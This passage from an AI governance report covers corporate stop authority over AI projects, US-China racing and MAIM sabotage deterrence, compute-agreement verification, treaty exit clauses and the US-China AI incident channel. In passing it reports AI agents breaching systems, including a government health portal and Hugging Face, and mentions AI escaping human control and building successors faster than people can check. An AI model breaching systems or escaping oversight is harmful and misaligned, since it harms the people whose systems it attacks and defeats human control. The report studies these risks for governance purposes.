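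OpenAI's proposal has no enforcement mechanism. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that it does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposal could restrain a company only by making waiting less of a disadvantage, because each developer would know that its rivals were observing the same limit. Developers would need a measure they all trust and someone to check it. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, so his legal thresholds could eventually use a better version of that measure.

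### A person who can say no

Both proposals need agreement from Congress or from rivals. *Who Can Say No?* starts with something that one company could do alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control over AI through many small delegations, until nobody has the authority to stop the system. They ask every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the company can stop a project, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
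2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do once AI systems build their successors too quickly for people to check them?

An acceptable answer must name who is responsible for the decision, give a date and a number that others can measure, and identify a power to stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has, the company must say so. The number of stops should not be used as a score, because a company that often changes its plans after an internal challenge may never need to stop.

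The paper proposes three measures. A company would record who made each important decision and who challenged it beforehand. An outside supervisor would read the full record and have the authority to stop the work. The company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If it builds a new version every 30 days but needs 45 days to check each one, its checks will be 90 days behind after six versions.

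For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop the work, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. They start with publication because it reveals nothing about a model's capabilities and does not slow the company down, so the first company to do it loses little. They examined 50 older safeguards, including referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But people remember the safeguards that grew, so a fair test would also count the small first steps that led nowhere.

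Publication would deter a company only weakly, but it could influence the person who decides. A chief executive may gain from a launch that is bad for the shareholders. If the record showed that the chief executive had overridden a written warning, it would be harder to spread the blame across a committee. The paper proposes judging the quality of the decision rather than its outcome, so that leaders would not avoid every risk. It also proposes protecting whoever says no, as some car factories protect workers who stop the production line. An executive who expects to win the race and be forgiven afterwards would probably still go ahead.

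### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. The charge is strongest against rules with high fixed costs, such as compulsory audits. A law could exempt companies below the frontier and set fines as a share of turnover, and an agency could pay for the tests with a levy on the largest developers.

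A waiting period's effect on competition would depend on what triggers it. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader would have to wait and a follower that was catching up would not. If both companies otherwise progressed at the same speed, a 90-day wait for each of two model generations would erase a six-month lead. Such a rule would help challengers, but a closer race could increase the pressure to cut corners.

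If the trigger were a fixed level of capability, the leader might have passed it before the law took effect, and every later company would have to wait at a point where the leader had not. Perplexity limits set just above the best existing model could also preserve the leaders' advantage until the safeguards improved. Congress could reduce this advantage by applying the rules to models that companies already use and letting smaller firms license safety tools at a regulated price.

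If the government licensed only testers that get most of their income from Anthropic or OpenAI, those companies could influence the standards that their challengers had to meet. Public funding and published criteria would help prevent this. Without such protections, the critics' suspicion is reasonable. But the possible harm from a reckless release does not depend on the company's size, and the clearest breaches so far have involved the largest companies.

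## Deterring escalation between states

A government can fine a developer, stop its sales or, under Amodei's plan, block its next training run. But it may choose not to if it fears a rival state more than it fears the developer. American officials who restrain American companies have to consider what China will do in the meantime, and Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States.

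### Why a home state may refuse to restrain its developer

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing in order to argue against it. The case starts from the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. AGI here means AI that at least matches the best people in every cognitive field. They illustrate the resulting choice with these payoffs.

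| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| State A races | 4 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

State A does better by racing, whatever State B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. A government that sees the choice this way may protect its developers even from warnings it believes.

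Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. A race leaves less time for safety work, and an AI system that escaped human control would harm the winner too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Suppose these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A state then does better to hold back if its rival does too. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice, so each state needs some reason to expect the other to hold back.

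The AI gap between the United States and China is small enough for both to think they can win. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

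In November President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That week the Commerce Department also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

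China's leaders talk more about shared rules. President Xi Jinping told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China is also competing. It opposed the new chip restrictions and in July founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown to 37 mostly developing countries, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories.

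Chip controls may make it easier for American companies to wait, but they make waiting less attractive to China. This helps to explain China's cool reaction to Amodei's call for slower development. He also wanted tighter export controls, so under his plan the race would slow but China would be further behind.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no great power would let a rival win such a race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a state that sees a rival close to AI dominance to disable the rival's project, because it would treat that dominance as a threat to its survival. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance.

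They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The paper claims that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, because AI projects are vulnerable and several states have the means to attack them. It also recommends steps to make the standoff more stable.

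A state can escalate gradually. It starts by spying to find out what a rival's developers are building. Its hackers, or its agents inside a laboratory, can then covertly spoil training runs, perhaps so subtly that the engineers blame a software fault. If this fails, the state can openly attack the computers or the power supply, and then bomb the data centre. It can escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

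The paper recommends that states explain these steps in advance, so that a rival does not mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. It also recommends that they build large data centres away from cities and make clear that ordinary AI services are not targets.

Under the payoffs above, the threat of sabotage can deter State A even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose State B holds back but will try to disable A's project if A races. If the attempt has probability s of succeeding, and success leaves A with nothing, racing is worth 4 × (1 − s) to A. When s is above 25%, this is less than the 3 that A gets by holding back. The 25% has no significance in itself because the payoffs only rank the outcomes.

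The threat works only if B can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development. A has to know which steps B would treat as such a bid, and believe that B could and would disable the project. A must also be confident that it will be safe if it holds back. Otherwise the threat gives A little reason to wait, just as the threat of export controls gives a developer little reason to wait if officials might impose them anyway.

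Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. They could therefore miss what may be the most dangerous step, using a new model to develop its successor, because this can happen in the same building as ordinary work. Suppose 5% of large projects are real bids for dominance, and a state's spies recognise 90% of them but also mistake 10% of the other projects for bids. Only about a third of their alarms would concern a real bid, so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

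### What could go wrong

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is usually hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, on incomplete intelligence, to prevent something that its rival may not be planning. Deciding when to attack is hard because AI usually improves in small steps. For example, AI systems might do 30% of a laboratory's research this year and 45% next year, with no obvious point at which a rival should intervene.

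A state that expects sabotage can also bury its data centres, give them their own power supply, cut them off from the internet and spread a training run across several sites. It can store copies of a model's weights elsewhere, so the model may survive an attack that destroys the building. But from outside, these precautions look much like preparations for a bid for dominance. If a rival learns that a protected site will open next year, it has a reason to attack this year, which is a version of the commitment problem.

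Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubted, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), that an attack would stop a determined state for long. Given the seven-month American lead, even a successful attack might lead to another. If China set the leading American project back by four months, the United States would still be three months ahead and China would have to attack again. If China set it back by 12 months, China would be five months ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to attack China's project.

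Each round also increases the risk of war. If a state fails to disable a project covertly, it must either give up or turn to more violent methods, and both sides in this case have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AGI race. They consider it particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They still think carefully designed deterrence, alongside cooperation, might help discourage racing.

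In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics, arguing that deterrence has never depended on perfect information or exact red lines. During the Cold War, neither superpower knew exactly what would provoke the other, and this uncertainty encouraged caution. They suggested drawing a line at AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves in a rapid, self-reinforcing cycle. Spies can also learn a good deal from companies with thousands of employees and many suppliers. A delay can be valuable because it gives governments time to negotiate.

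These are reasonable answers to the demand for certainty. They do less to address false alarms, since a state that attacks too early can start the conflict it wanted to prevent. The value of a delay also depends on how governments use it. If they only repair the damage and protect the next data centre better, the next attack will probably have to be more violent.

The threat of sabotage could make a home state more willing to restrain its developers. If American officials believed that China would disable a particular training run, they would have a reason to stop the run themselves, even if they thought it was safe. China's warning would then influence a company over which China has no legal authority. But the officials might instead station soldiers around the data centre and tell the company to work faster.

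### How to check an agreement

States could avoid much of this danger by agreeing on limits and checking that everyone keeps to them. Many proposals would limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model, because training a frontier model takes a lot of specialised chips and electricity. Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten ways to check such agreements in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The table covers the main approaches.

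| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres and new construction | What the chips are computing; small or disguised sites |
| Customs records, factory inspections and a register of chips | Large purchases; chips that have gone missing | Chips bought or smuggled before the register began |
| Visits to data centres | Undeclared hardware; unexpected connections between machines | Changes between visits; sites that inspectors do not know about |
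| Training records that inspectors can check | Forbidden training on declared chips | Training on undeclared chips |
| Chips that report their location or use | Chips that someone has moved or put to a forbidden use | Older chips without this function; tampering |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check a developer's training records. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

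Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 300 of the declared chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from that run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, the chance falls to 26%. If the run uses only chips that the country never declared, the chance is zero. Inspectors therefore need several methods, and finding hidden chips is probably the hardest part.

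Even perfect checks on computing power would not freeze AI capabilities because, as Finke points out, developers would continue to improve their training data and algorithms. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, after two years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that would have needed nine times that limit at the start. After five years, the multiple would be 243. The parties could lower the limit over time or restrict capabilities directly, but they would then need tests that a developer could not easily cheat.

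### How a state leaves

A government will hesitate to sign an agreement it cannot leave, but if leaving is easy, the parties have to worry about who will leave first. Finke examined how eight earlier agreements or sets of agreements deal with this problem, including arms control treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets a goal that would end the whole treaty once it was reached. They mainly regulate what happens when a dissatisfied state wants to leave.

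He recommends an initial term of five years for an agreement limiting computing power among the NATO states and China. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. These would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

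The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on specific cuts. Because AI develops much faster than ozone damage, Finke would apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

He rejects simpler conditions as a complete solution. If the agreement expired on a fixed date, developers could spend the last year preparing to race. If it ended after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the agreement could cause one. A lack of accidents under strict limits would also be weak evidence that development would be safe without them.

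Before the five years are over, a state could withdraw only because of extraordinary events, and only with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier training so far took around four months. If a country that has not signed gets enough chips for a frontier training run and starts to build a data centre, the parties should therefore be free to respond by the time it can start training. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

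His recommendation contains no separate penalty for the first state to leave, and the notice period only partly removes the advantage of leaving first. A state that plans to leave can start building before it gives notice. Suppose it needs 12 months to build a data centre and gives four months' notice eight months into construction, so that it finishes on the day it becomes free to train. If its rivals start building only when they receive the notice and also need 12 months, it gains a lead of eight months. If they can build in four months, it gains no lead. In general, the lead is the rivals' construction time minus the notice period.

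A 12-month notice period would remove this lead, but it could leave the parties bound for eight months after a fast outsider had started training. Inspecting construction sites could partly resolve this conflict by letting the parties see preparations to leave before notice is given. They could also agree that one state's departure releases everyone on the same day. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of navies, worked roughly like this. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for all its parties at the end of 1936. This meant the other parties were not bound while Japan built freely, but it also meant that the treaty no longer limited any of their navies.

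States do use exit clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation, unless states can build a system in which each holds a key that can stop the others' AI hardware. Such a system would remove most of the reward for leaving first, but it would require trust that rivals rarely have.

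### The American and Chinese talks

Washington and Beijing are a long way from such an agreement. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said it would take place in November.

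The White House calls its dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept its own.

InfoCom noted that the September announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents the governments would report or what they would tell each other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

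*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more detailed agenda for November. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the talks closer to preventing accidents, whereas incident reporting deals with them afterwards.

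The US and China had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next exchange, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But VOA points out that no written statement after the meeting included this. Trump said they had also agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

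The UN wants an arrangement that covers more countries. In November, Guterres called for a common framework within a year, which would mean late 2027 if governments met the deadline. The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel and the dialogue can inform governments and bring them together, but they cannot inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

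### What a warning through the channel could stop

The channel would be most useful after an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that had broken into websites or other systems in either country. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, a quick message could help the hospital disconnect the affected machines. It could also persuade Beijing that the breach was not a deliberate attack, and so prevent it from retaliating.

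For that to work, Washington would have to know about the accident. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to announce that its models were responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, it might have known about the attack for days before any American official could explain it, though Beijing could still have used the channel to ask.

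The most serious incidents would also need a faster route. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected systems such as those that control nuclear weapons, the information should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two militaries hold separate crisis talks, most recently in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress on a memorandum to prevent military accidents has been slow, even though the two countries have practised this kind of communication for much longer than they have discussed AI.

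A warning before an accident would face more suspicion. Suppose China told the United States that a method at an American laboratory made models likely to escape control. The Commerce Department could act on this, as it acted on Amazon's report in June. But the warning could be an attempt to slow a competitor, and China might be unable to prove its claim without revealing how its spies got the information or what its own models could do. The channel gives neither side a way to check the other's evidence.

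The channel could do even less about a deliberate bid for dominance, because a state making one would have good reason to keep it secret. Its rival could use the channel to threaten sabotage unless the work stopped. A private threat might be clearer than a public one and easier to obey without losing face. But for the threat to work, the rival would have to discover the project, decide that it had crossed a line, and convince the other government that it would be safe if it stopped.
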